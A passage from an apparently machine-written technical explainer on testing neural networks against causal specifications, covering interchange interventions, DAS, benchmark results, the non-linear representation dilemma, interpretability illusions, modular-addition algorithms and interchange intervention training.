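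When they sorted the inputs, $o_1 \land o_2$ was false for nearly all inputs in the first bucket and true for those in the second. Swaps mostly worked within each bucket and often failed between them. We would expect this pattern if the earlier place carries only $o_3$. Whenever $o_1 \land o_2$ is false, $o_5$ equals $o_3$, so a part that carries $o_3$ looks as though it carries the whole output.

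We can check this against the score. Suppose $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ are independent and each true half the time. If the swap transfers only $o_3$, the network outputs "true" whenever $o_3$ is true in the source, as the specification requires. If $o_3$ is false in the source, the two agree only when $o_1 \land o_2$ has the same value in the base and the source. The expected IIA is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(\tfrac{3}{4}\big)^2 + \big(\tfrac{1}{4}\big)^2\Big] \approx 0.81,$$

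which is close to 0.78. A swap with no effect at all would score about 0.53.

The high IIA in the second bucket is weaker evidence than it appears. When $o_1 \land o_2$ is true, the output is always "true", so a swap between two such inputs would count as a success even if it had no effect. The contrast between the buckets is the useful evidence, because it shows that the specification needs a variable for $o_1 \land o_2$.

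Li and colleagues added this variable, called it $o_4$, and searched again. They found a near-perfect match for it in layer 7 and a partial match in layer 5. Sorting the inputs by the partial match separated them according to $o_1$, which suggested splitting $o_4$ into $o_1$ and $o_2$. They concluded that GPT-2 computes $(o_1 \land o_2) \lor o_3$ and not $(o_1 \lor o_3) \land (o_2 \lor o_3)$, although the two formulas always give the same output.

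If researchers choose inputs because the swaps between them worked, IIA in the chosen group will be high even if the explanation is wrong. To guard against this, they use the classifier to test whether the boundary also holds for new inputs, and in the logic task it did.

### Stories and cities

Li and colleagues also tested two models they hadn't trained. They gave Google's Gemma-2-2B-Instruct ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and asked who had filled a particular container. According to the specification, the model finds the position of the relevant statement and uses that position to retrieve the name.

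The researchers swapped activations in both directions between every pair of 512 prompts, about 260,000 swaps in total. Only 24% of pairs were linked. The specification worked well when the relevant statement was one of the first three or the last, but poorly for those in between. New inputs selected by a rule based on these positions had an IIA of 90%, and those selected by a classifier using the model's internal features had an IIA of 98%. Earlier researchers had found the same weakness by checking each position by hand.

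The third test used Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model that can complete sentences about which language people speak in a city. A version of DAS searched for a part of the activations that carries the language without affecting other facts, such as the city's time zone. IIA was only 14.3% on held-out pairs. Sorting produced one bucket of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. The other languages were left in a group with very low IIA.

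These two buckets don't show that the model has a language variable in that place. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should change nothing, so a swap that has no effect passes the test. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that the learned part doesn't represent language in general. Before using a bucket to support a safety or fairness claim, it's worth checking how many of its swaps should have changed the answer.

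### Which methods find the right variables?

It's hard to know whether a method has found the right mechanism in a trained model, because usually nobody knows what the mechanism is. *InterpBench* (2024) avoids this problem by using a variant of interchange intervention training to build known mechanisms into 86 small transformers. One completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name.

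Mueller and colleagues trained a similar model to test methods that rate the importance of each connection in a network. They scored a method by how often it rates a connection that belongs to the known mechanism above one that doesn't, so guessing gives about 0.5. The best method, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients, scored 0.81. A method that measures each effect directly scored only 0.28, although it did very well on GPT-2. They suggest two reasons for the low score. The method was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and the effects of changing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together.

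MIB tests how well methods locate variables by using specifications that researchers consider plausible, and scores the methods by IIA. The table shows the best result in any layer of Llama-3.1-8B, as a percentage. The last row comes from a follow-up competition in which one team added a non-linear step to DAS (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

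| What the researchers swap | Answer's position, simple questions | Answer's position, science questions | City's continent | City's country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 91 | 84 | 83 | 64 |
| Selected neurons | 73 | 82 | 80 | 59 |
| Selected principal components | 74 | 83 | 74 | 54 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 65 | 67 | 72 | 57 |
| All activations at that place | 68 | 72 | 62 | 53 |
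| Non-linear version of DAS | 94 | not tested | 89 | 78 |

DAS did better than the other original methods on all four variables. It has an advantage because only it uses the specification to build its directions, while the others can only select from existing neurons or features. Sparse autoencoder features, which researchers often hope will correspond to meaningful concepts, generally did no better than ordinary neurons. None of the methods did well on the carried digit in two-digit addition.

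The non-linear version scores highest, but Arad and colleagues warn that such a flexible mapping may learn the variable instead of finding it in the model. The specifications are also only plausible accounts of how Llama works. A higher IIA shows that a method is better at producing the predicted outputs, but we can't check the method's findings against a known mechanism, as we can with a purpose-built model.

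Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. In tests of how Llama represents the languages spoken in cities, DAS scored 70% in MIB but 14.3% in Li and colleagues' study. MIB balances its prompts so that half the swaps should leave the answer unchanged, so a swap with no effect would score around 50%. Li and colleagues also tried to separate language from five other facts about a city, compared with two in MIB.

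Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion parameters, is the largest model in any of these studies. The tasks are small too: checking a price, answering multiple-choice questions, adding two-digit numbers, recalling facts about cities and working out from a few sentences who did what. All have short answers that are easy to mark, and most of the specifications have only one or two internal variables. A specification for a lending decision or for honest behaviour would probably need many more, and the right output after each swap would be much harder to determine.

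## Can a network pass the test without having the structure?

Arad and colleagues warned that a flexible mapping may learn a variable instead of finding it in the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if the mapping can be any invertible function of each layer's activations, then under fairly mild assumptions, every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task. A test that allowed all such mappings therefore could not distinguish between two algorithms for the same task.

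### How a mapping can supply the answers

The rotations in DAS preserve the distances between activations. An invertible function can send activations anywhere, as long as no two end up in the same place. To see why this is too much freedom, take a network that adds three numbers correctly and a specification that first computes $S_1 = x + y$. We can build a perfect mapping for any layer in which different inputs produce different activations:

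1. Give the activations that each input produces a new set of coordinates, chosen so that every coordinate identifies the input on its own. There are enough real numbers to do this, because someone could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended.
2. Pair one coordinate with $S_1$. It identifies the input, so it determines $x + y$.
3. Swap that coordinate, with [1, 3, 5] as the base and [4, 5, 6] as the source. The result mixes the coordinates of two inputs, and no single input produces it. We are therefore free to decide which activations it stands for.
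4. Choose activations that no input produces and that make the rest of the network output 14, as the specification requires.

The last step always works, because infinitely many unused activations lead to each output. For example, activations very close to those for [7, 7, 0] would work, since that input also adds up to 14. The network doesn't need to compute $x + y$ anywhere, because the mapping already contains the right answer for every pair of inputs and the network only has to output it.

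The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, which is true of text and digital images. It also assumes that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer has activations leading to each possible output, and that the network is large enough to give each variable a place in the right order. The network must also solve the task.

The theorem shows that a mapping exists, but not that it can be learned from data. To test this, the researchers replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network. The first task was to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike. IIA for the two-step algorithm fell sharply in the network's third layer with rotations, but was nearly perfect in every layer with the non-linear mapping. Even a network with random weights reached more than 80%, on a task with only two possible answers.

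They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The specification has one internal variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated. For randomly initialised models of every size, the non-linear mapping reached an IIA of 100% because the mapping itself had learned the task. These models can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

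The largest model started to learn the task around training step 3,000. A non-linear mapping with eight layers scored close to 100% throughout training, but the score for rotations rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. The researchers take this as an intuitive reason to prefer rotations, though they say they can't justify it formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may also have learned part of the task.

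### The dispute over idle pathways

Researchers had already debated whether rotations are safe. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap along a single direction can work by activating a pathway the network doesn't normally use. They illustrated this with a network that copies its input. On input $x$, its three hidden units hold $x$, 0 and $x$, and its output weights are 0, 2 and 1. The table shows the swap with base input 1 and source input 5.

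| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run on 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary run on 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with unit 3 swapped | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base with units 1 and 2 both swapped | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base with a swap along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last swap produces the 5 that a copying specification predicts, although swapping both units in full has no effect. Only unit 2 can affect the output, and it is 0 for every input, while unit 1 varies with the input. The two runs differ by 4 in unit 1, and the swap splits that difference equally between the two units, which activates unit 2 by the amount needed to produce 5.

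Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They report finding it in GPT-2 on the task of completing a sentence with the right name, in a layer that earlier work had found contributes almost nothing. They also found it when models recall facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The illusion may explain why researchers can change a fact by adjusting weights in a layer that doesn't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues don't reject DAS, though. In the same name task, they used it to find a direction that does carry the relevant information, and confirmed the direction's role with further experiments.

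Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the toy network can equally be described as computing $x - x + x$. The direction halfway between units 1 and 2 contributes $x$, the perpendicular direction in the same plane contributes $-x$, and unit 3 contributes $x$. On this description, the swap changes a real pathway whose effect another pathway usually cancels. Makelov and colleagues had considered this reading but found it implausible for real models, because their results suggest that such cancelling pairs would exist in nearly every layer of a certain type between two communicating parts.

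The reply also challenges their test for illusions. The test splits a direction into a part that has no effect on the output of the next weights and a part that does, then repeats the swap using only the second part. If the effect shrinks a lot, the direction counts as an illusion. Wu and colleagues apply this test to unit 3, which everyone agrees is the right place to intervene in the toy network. The output becomes 1.8 instead of 5, so the test wrongly classifies a sound direction as an illusion.

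This result depends on whether the shortened direction is rescaled to length 1. Wu and colleagues say that the original code does this and that it makes the problem worse, but rescaling restores the output to 5, so unit 3 passes. The misleading direction then passes too. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and unit 3 keeps only 20%. In this network, the test can't identify the misleading direction with either version, which supports the reply's broader criticism.

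Their criticism of the evidence from GPT-2 is stronger. Makelov and colleagues measured how far a swap shifted the gap between the scores of the two names. IIA for the suspect layers was only 0–4.2%, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. That IIA is too low to count as a match under the usual test. The experiment shows that idle pathways can shift a real model's scores, but not that they can produce a convincing pass.

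The disagreement may be narrower than it looks, since Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 version of Makelov and colleagues' paper. Both descriptions of the toy network are algebraically correct. The last row of the table proves that we can control the output by changing units 1 and 2, but the row above it is good evidence that these units don't help to produce the output in ordinary runs.

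### Joining two unrelated directions

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a mapping can also mislead by joining two unrelated directions, even if the network uses both. One direction separates the inputs into two groups, and the other steers the output.

They start with a thought experiment in which a language model correctly chooses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. Someone adds a neuron that is −1 when the subject is male and +1 when the subject is female, but gives it no outgoing connections, so the enlarged model behaves exactly like the original. They then consider the absurd specification that gender determines the verb, so that "The man next to the counter" takes "is" and "The woman next to the counter" takes "are".

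The mapping pairs gender with the direction halfway between the new neuron and the direction that controls the verb. The new neuron's value differs by 2 between the sentence about the woman (the source) and the sentence about the man (the base). The swap splits this difference equally, moving the activations by 1 along the new neuron and by 1 along the verb direction. If the move along the verb direction is large enough, the model switches from "is" to "are".

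A rotation has to read the source's value and write it to the base along the same direction. Other invertible linear mappings have more freedom, because they can also stretch and skew the activations. Let $u$ be a direction that separates inputs by gender and $v$ a perpendicular one that steers the verb, both of length 1. With a suitable linear mapping, the swap replaces the base's activations $h_b$ with

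$$h^* = h_b + \big(u \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,(u + \lambda v),$$

where $h_s$ is the source's activations. If the two sentences differ in gender, the first bracket is large, and $\lambda$ must be big enough for the swap to change the verb. If they have the same gender, the bracket is small, and $\lambda$ must be small enough to leave the verb alone. Sutter and colleagues prove that some $\lambda$ does both whenever the two groups of inputs are compact enough and far enough apart. They prove a similar theorem for rotations, with stricter conditions.

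The hand-built adding network from earlier, whose first hidden unit is idle, shows that such a match can be complete. Its hidden units hold $x + y$, $x + y + z$ and $z$, and it outputs the middle one. Suppose the mapping's coordinates are the first unit, the middle unit minus the first, and the last unit. On [1, 3, 5], these coordinates are 4, 5 and 5. Replacing the 4 with 9 and converting back changes the middle unit, and therefore the output, from 9 to 14. With this mapping, IIA for $S_1$ is 100%, while no rotation can do this exactly here.

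The gender example is less worrying, because anyone who also checks behavioural accuracy would reject its specification. Without any swap, the model writes "The woman next to the counter is", where the specification requires "are". When both sentences have the same gender, the proof shows only that the swap leaves the verb unchanged, so the verb matches the specification after the swap only if it matched before.

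A second case doesn't have this weakness. Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99% of two-digit additions right. A plausible specification has a variable for whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry, but 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. Swapping the second sum's carry value into the first should change the output from 91 to 81. No one had managed this swap with rotations. Sutter and colleagues added a linear transformation of just two of the rotated coordinates, and the swaps then worked well.

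Several results suggest that the match is spurious. The same method could use the presence or absence of a carry to shift the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy, but no sensible way of adding has a carry that changes the total by 7. The researchers also mapped how the output changes across the plane defined by the two coordinates. Sums with and without a carry are separated along one diagonal, but the answer changes along the other. In a similar map for genuine subject-verb agreement, sentences with singular subjects already lay in the region where the model chooses singular verbs.

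When they then removed the plane from the model's activations, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The drop is slightly larger than a random plane would usually cause, but far too small for a variable that about half of all additions depend on. Llama must handle carries somehow, but it doesn't seem to use these two directions to do it.

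### Several algorithms for one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) showed that several algorithms can match the same network and that one algorithm can match several different parts of it. This is called non-identifiability, and it is sometimes harmless. For example, Alpaca matches both the lower-limit specification and the one with both limits.

The problem is more serious when the same network matches competing algorithms. Suppose the hand-built adding network had another idle unit, holding $y + z$. A mapping like the one above would then also match the network to an algorithm that computes $y + z$ first, again with an IIA of 100%. The network would pass the test for both algorithms, although its output depends on neither intermediate sum. Sutter and colleagues suggest that spurious links between directions contribute to non-identifiability in this way.

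Swaps can also put a network in a state that no input produces. In the copying network, unit 2 is 0 on every input, but the misleading swap sets it to 2. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless cases, in which the unnatural component doesn't affect later parts of the network, from pernicious ones, in which it activates a hidden pathway.

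Checking for unnatural states would catch the misleading swap in the copying network, but it could miss the gender example, because the model often reaches similar values along the verb direction, though not for sentences with singular subjects. The check could also reject good mappings, because almost every swap combines activations that come from two different inputs and would never occur together.

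### Tightening the test

In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues respond to the triviality theorem by asking what the explanation is for. If the goal is only to explain and control one precisely defined behaviour, they are inclined to accept even a contrived mapping, since it shows how to change the output predictably. They compare the theorem to Richens and Everitt's, in which good performance also guarantees that some structure can be found.

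That comparison seems too generous. To build the mapping in the proof, someone must already know the specification's answer for every swap. The same construction works just as well for rival algorithms, so its success gives us no reason to prefer one algorithm to another.

Geiger and colleagues give a better answer for cases where people want to predict behaviour on new inputs. A mapping helps with this only if it relies on parts that the network itself uses. Researchers therefore have a reason to restrict the mapping, for instance to rotations, and to check it on inputs they didn't use to find it.

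The general proof doesn't apply if the mapping is restricted to rotations, and rotations also failed to produce the spurious carry. But the restriction doesn't rule out the misleading direction in the copying network. It may also exclude real structure, if networks encode some variables non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such variable in a pretrained large language model, though researchers have found clearly non-linear encodings in small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that models' representations are too complex for simple linear mappings.

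A stricter option is to pair variables only with whole neurons. This would exclude both the misleading direction in the copying network and the gender example, because swapping an idle neuron does nothing. The restriction would be natural if most neurons responded to only one thing. But a variable could be spread across many neurons, each of which also responds to other things or carries only part of the value. In the task with two pairs of objects, mappings to neurons generally scored worst, but as the rotated AND network showed, a low score doesn't necessarily mean the structure is absent.

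Testing on new inputs exposes many of the mappings that have only learned the answers. In the Pythia experiment, IIA was low when the names used for testing differed from those used for training. Good mappings can also help predict what a model will do. Huang and colleagues (2025), cited by Geiger and colleagues, found that internal variables helped to predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

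But spurious links can generalise too. Sutter and colleagues used the topic of a review to control whether Llama called it positive or negative. They trained the mapping on words such as "movie" and "meal" and tested it on others such as "concert" and "breakfast". On average, swapping the topic multiplied the odds of the intended label over the other by 37. The mapping worked on new words because the model separates food from entertainment in general, whether or not it uses that distinction to judge sentiment.

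The most direct way to check whether a network needs what the mapping found is to remove it, but removing too little can mislead. In the copying network, removing only the misleading direction turns the hidden units on input 1 into 0.5, −0.5 and 1, and the output drops to 0. This makes the direction look essential, but removing both of the units it spans leaves the output at 1. Removing a single direction can disturb an idle pathway, just as a swap can. Sutter and colleagues avoided this problem in the carry experiment by removing the whole plane that their mapping used.

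Absurd specifications are a useful control alongside random networks. If a mapping scores as well when the specification says to carry 7 as when it says to carry 1, a high score is weak evidence of how the trained network adds. Researchers can run both controls without knowing the true mechanism.

### When the structure is there but the test fails

A network can also fail the test because it stores a variable more than once. Suppose a network computes $x + y$ in two units and outputs their average plus $z$. With [1, 3, 5] as the base and [4, 5, 6] as the source, swapping one of the units gives 6.5 + 5 = 11.5, which fails the test. Swapping both gives the correct output, 14. The network computes the specified sum, but a researcher who swaps one unit at a time will miss it.

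In other cases, parts of the network that are usually inactive take over when something upstream changes. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues found that when they disabled a layer of a language model with 7 billion parameters, later layers typically compensated for about 70% of the lost output. A swap can therefore overwrite the right variable and still have little effect. Removal tests have the same problem. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the small drop in Llama's accuracy is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't need the two directions.

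The search for a mapping can also fail. For the task with two pairs of objects, the Pythia researchers tried an algorithm that copies the first object before making any comparison. IIA stayed around 50% even with the non-linear mapping. Further experiments suggested that the hidden layers contained the object's identity, but that the mapping was too small to use it. The two smallest Pythia models scored lower after full training than with random weights, which would be very odd if the score measured only how much of the algorithm a model had learned.

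### How much a pass or a fail proves

Passing the test on new inputs is good evidence that researchers can change the network's output in the way the specification predicts, but weaker evidence that the network normally produces its output that way. To support the second claim, the mapping should also fail on random networks and absurd specifications, and removing every part of the network the mapping uses should damage performance, unless there is evidence that other parts can take over.

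A developer who can choose the mapping after seeing the results can keep making it more flexible until the network passes. If a pass has consequences, such as permission to deploy a model, whoever requires the match should therefore fix the permitted mappings, the test inputs and the controls in advance.

Failing on ordinary outputs is decisive, because it means the specification gets the network's behaviour wrong. A failure on swaps is much weaker evidence, since it shows only that one kind of mapping, in the places researchers searched, didn't produce the predicted effects. That evidence is stronger if the same search succeeds on similar networks with a known mechanism built in, like those in *InterpBench*. Without such a check, a failed search for the carry in Llama could mean that the model adds in some other way, or that the carry is somewhere the search couldn't reach.

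## What if another mechanism works as well?

Even if a careful search shows that a network lacks the specified structure, the network may use another sound method, such as adding three numbers by starting with $y + z$. The best-studied example is addition on a clock.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers from 0 to 58 this way, with the count returning to 0 at 59. Many networks learned to place the numbers around circles. On each circle, the number $a$ has coordinates $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/59$ and $k$ is a whole number that determines how far apart consecutive numbers are.

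The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. It does this by multiplying coordinates, as in

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$

with a similar formula for the sine. Each candidate answer $c$ then gets the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest for the right answer.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

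All pairs with the same modular sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. It uses absolute values to ignore which side of the centre the midpoint falls on, and the score for $c$ is approximately

$$\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

The extra factor is a weakness. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the algorithm can't tell them apart, even though their sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but when $k = 1$ and the numbers differ by 29, the factor is only about 0.03.

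Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of $k$, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, the Pizza network reached 91.4% and a Clock network reached 100%.

Both complete networks got every answer right, but their scores distinguish them. In the Pizza network, the score of the correct answer depends strongly on the difference between $a$ and $b$. The Pizza formula explains about 99% of the variation in this network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. Zhong and colleagues found that networks with stronger attention tended to learn the Clock. They suggest this is because attention can multiply, while ordinary units can easily compute absolute values.

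### One algorithm or two?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that these are two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they reanalysed Zhong and colleagues' networks and trained hundreds more. In both the Clock and the Pizza networks, the signals entering the first hidden layer after attention formed a flat disc, the pattern that midpoints make. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

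That conclusion undermines the Clock label, but the two original networks still differ in how they score answers. Zhong and colleagues measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how independent the correct answer's score is of the distance between the two numbers. The Clock network scored 0.85 and the Pizza network 0.17. The two networks may share a first step and differ later.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) treat the Clock and the Pizza as the same abstract algorithm with different low-level details. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each circle in a network narrows the answer down to a group of likely values, and the right answer is the one that belongs to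 every group.

The level at which a specification is written affects which networks it accepts. A specification that contains only $a$, $b$ and their modular sum fits both networks, but one that also requires the Clock's multiplications could reject a network that never makes a mistake.

Networks that learn the same algorithm can still differ in practical ways. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) varied how training updates the weights of networks that add modulo 31. Every method that led to good performance on new pairs produced the same circle-based algorithm, not the Pizza algorithm. But the method affected whether the algorithm was spread over the equivalent of 154 or 254 of a layer's 256 neurons. The more spread-out networks held up better when the researchers deleted neurons, while the more concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as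 fast.

### Adding months in base 10

According to *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. The model also arranges the months in a circle, so one might expect it to move around that circle instead.

The main evidence comes from swaps in the model's middle layers. Copying activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Copying them from the question about August into an unrelated sum tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114. Swaps from month questions into sums gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too high by 100, and never produced a month. Month questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, led to different numbers. In these layers, the model has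 evidently not yet converted the sum to a month.

The same few neurons do much of the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. Switching off 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer, cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the layer's other neurons instead left accuracy at 86%. The 28 neurons respond to patterns that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and these periods suit base-10 numbers but not a cycle of 12 months.

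Adding first and converting afterwards is a perfectly good algorithm, but Llama often gets the conversion wrong. The researchers asked about steps of up to two full cycles:

| Task | Accuracy when the sum stays within one cycle | Accuracy when it goes past the end |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 100% | 61% |

For example, Llama fails on "twenty months after October", although swaps suggest that it correctly computes 10 + 20 = 30. On the month questions it got wrong, 63% of swaps revealed the correct sum.

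A network that adds in base 10 could still convert every sum correctly, so failing to move around a 12-month circle doesn't by itself cause errors. A researcher who tested only for that movement would have found a mismatch and might have blamed it for the errors. The revised specification is more useful because it locates the errors in the conversion and predicts which questions will produce them.

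### When the specification is wrong

Experts can also leave out a cause. In the specification for loan defaults, losing a job makes default more likely only by lowering income. Almost everyone in the training data who loses a job also loses income, so a network that gives job loss a separate effect makes the same predictions as the specification. But when researchers run the network on a borrower who has lost a job and swap in the activation for an employed borrower's income, the specification requires a low risk of default, and the network still predicts a high one.

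The network might be right. Someone living on severance pay has a normal income for now but may default when the payments end. If the network is right, training it to match the specification would make it worse. To find out, the lender needs data on people who lost their jobs but kept their incomes. The disagreement is about borrowers, so looking inside the network wouldn't resolve it.

A true specification can also describe a less accurate method. In Liu and colleagues' orbit experiments, a test for Newton's law would have rejected the networks that predicted best. Rejecting them could be a mistake, depending on whether they will ever be used to predict orbits that aren't ellipses.

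### Several specifications for one network

A network may also follow different specifications on different inputs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, $x$, $y$ and $z$, without error, then tested each layer against several specifications. Up to layer 4, the model kept the three numbers separate, and by layer 11 only their total remained. In between, no partial sum matched on every swap, but $x + y$ matched best, probably because the model processes its input from left to right and can combine $x$ and $y$ before it reaches $z$.

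They therefore assigned different inputs to different specifications:

1. For each specification, collect the inputs on which swaps succeed most often, stopping before the group's IIA falls below a chosen level.
2. Assign the largest group to its specification.
3. Repeat with the remaining inputs.
4. Give any inputs left at the end a specification with no intermediate steps, which always fits but explains nothing.

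The benefit was clearest in a second task, which had only 64 possible inputs. GPT-2 had to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not $x$ and $y$)". It could work out the bracket first or use De Morgan's laws to rewrite the expression as "$x$ or not $y$". When every swap had to succeed, single specifications covered at most about half of the inputs. One mixture covered 75%, and another, which included a variable from the De Morgan method, covered 88%. When only 80% of swaps had to succeed, single specifications covered every input, so the mixtures had no advantage.

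Some of this improvement comes from grouping inputs by which swaps succeed, as with Li and colleagues' buckets. A mixture is much more informative if its groups follow a simple rule, such as one specification for $x \le 3$ and another for larger values.

### Finding the algorithm without a hypothesis

For some tasks, nobody can even list candidate algorithms. People can propose algorithms for two-digit addition because they know how to add, but they don't know what a network trained on protein folding should compute. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the causal model from the activations instead.

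They assume that neurons influence one another through a small number of hidden factors, which serve as the variables of the causal model. Each factor must have at least one neuron that influences only that factor and at least one neuron influenced only by that factor. With some further assumptions, they prove that the data determine the factors, up to their order and scale. They also have to choose the right number of factors in advance.

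In simulated systems where the theory allows perfect recovery, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. This is weaker evidence of recovery than it seems, because randomly mixing the true factors still gave correlations of 0.64–0.70 in a subset of these experiments.

Saulus and colleagues then studied five small networks trained to recognise multiples of 6 up to one million. A person would probably check whether the number is divisible by both 2 and 3. One learned factor correlated at 0.80 with divisibility by 2. On a more flexible measure, the match was 0.55 for divisibility by 6 and only 0.32 for divisibility by 3. Unrelated properties, such as divisibility by 7, scored at most 0.14 on that measure.

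The researchers say the result is hard to interpret because the networks might use another strategy, such as a heuristic that works only up to a million. But a fully general strategy could also give a low score for divisibility by 3. Since 10, 100, 1,000 and so on all leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 6, a network could add the last digit to four times the sum of the other digits and check whether the result is a multiple of 6. For 132, this gives 2 + 4 × (1 + 3) = 18, so 132 is a multiple of 6. This method works for numbers of any length without checking divisibility by 3 separately. The networks may also check divisibility by 3 after all, and the search may have missed it. Interventions on the learned factors could help distinguish these possibilities, but the researchers leave those to future work.

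### Different or unsound?

A mismatch is a difference rather than a flaw if someone can state the network's own algorithm and show that it works on the inputs that matter. The Pizza network meets this standard, because its formula is known and it gets all 3,481 pairs right. The same formula shows that a Pizza network with one circle is unsound, and it can be used to identify the pairs that network will handle poorly. The skin-lesion network's reliance on surgical ink is just as easy to state but clearly unsound.

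This suggests that the network need only match some causal model that people can check on new inputs, even if it isn't the one they first specified.

Often nobody can say what algorithm a network uses. Only about a third of the one-layer networks in Zhong and colleagues' main experiments arranged the numbers in circles, and the researchers left the other networks' methods for later study. If such a network doesn't match the specified structure, there is one less reason to trust it beyond the tested inputs, but the mismatch isn't a reason to expect it to fail. With 3,481 inputs this hardly matters, because anyone can test them all. When a task has too many inputs to test, output tests on some of them are the only evidence that the network works on the rest.

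Finding a sound algorithm somewhere in the network also isn't enough. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that a language model's outputs come from many parallel mechanisms, some more reliable than others. On their account, trust requires a sound mechanism that the model uses on the right inputs and that controls the output. For example, Llama often computes the right sum for a question about months, but that is little help if it then gives the wrong month.

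## Can the structure be trained in, and does it help?

If a network lacks the specified structure, researchers can try to train it in. Geiger and colleagues introduced interchange intervention training (IIT) for this purpose in a 2022 paper. They argue that IIT makes a network easier to interpret and improves its performance on inputs unlike its training data.

### How to train on swaps

As with the AND network, IIT adjusts the weights $\theta$ to bring the output after each swap closer to the one the specification predicts. The loss it reduces is

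$$\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(H_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\; N^{\theta}_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big).$$

The formula uses the same symbols as the definition of IIA, but replaces the count of agreements with a loss that training can reduce gradually. Researchers usually add the ordinary loss on inputs without swaps.

A swap joins two runs of the same network into one computation. Suppose $L$ should hold $x + y$, and copying its activation from the source run on [4, 5, 6] into the base run on [1, 3, 5] gives 12 instead of 14. The source run may have written the wrong value at $L$, or the base run may have misread it. Backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error, goes through both runs. Weights before the swap therefore receive an update from each run, and the network learns to write and read the value in the same code.

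Geiger and colleagues prove that if this loss is zero over all pairs of inputs, the specification is a causal abstraction of the network. No term in the sum can be negative, so if the total is zero, every term is zero. Geiger and colleagues assume that each term is zero only when the two outputs agree, so every swap must have the predicted effect.

The guarantee covers one internal variable at a time, under the chosen mapping. Real training doesn't meet its conditions, because researchers can only sample pairs and the usual losses approach zero without reaching it. Zero loss also isn't necessary, since the AND network passed every swap while its loss was still positive. In practice, researchers still judge the result by IIA.

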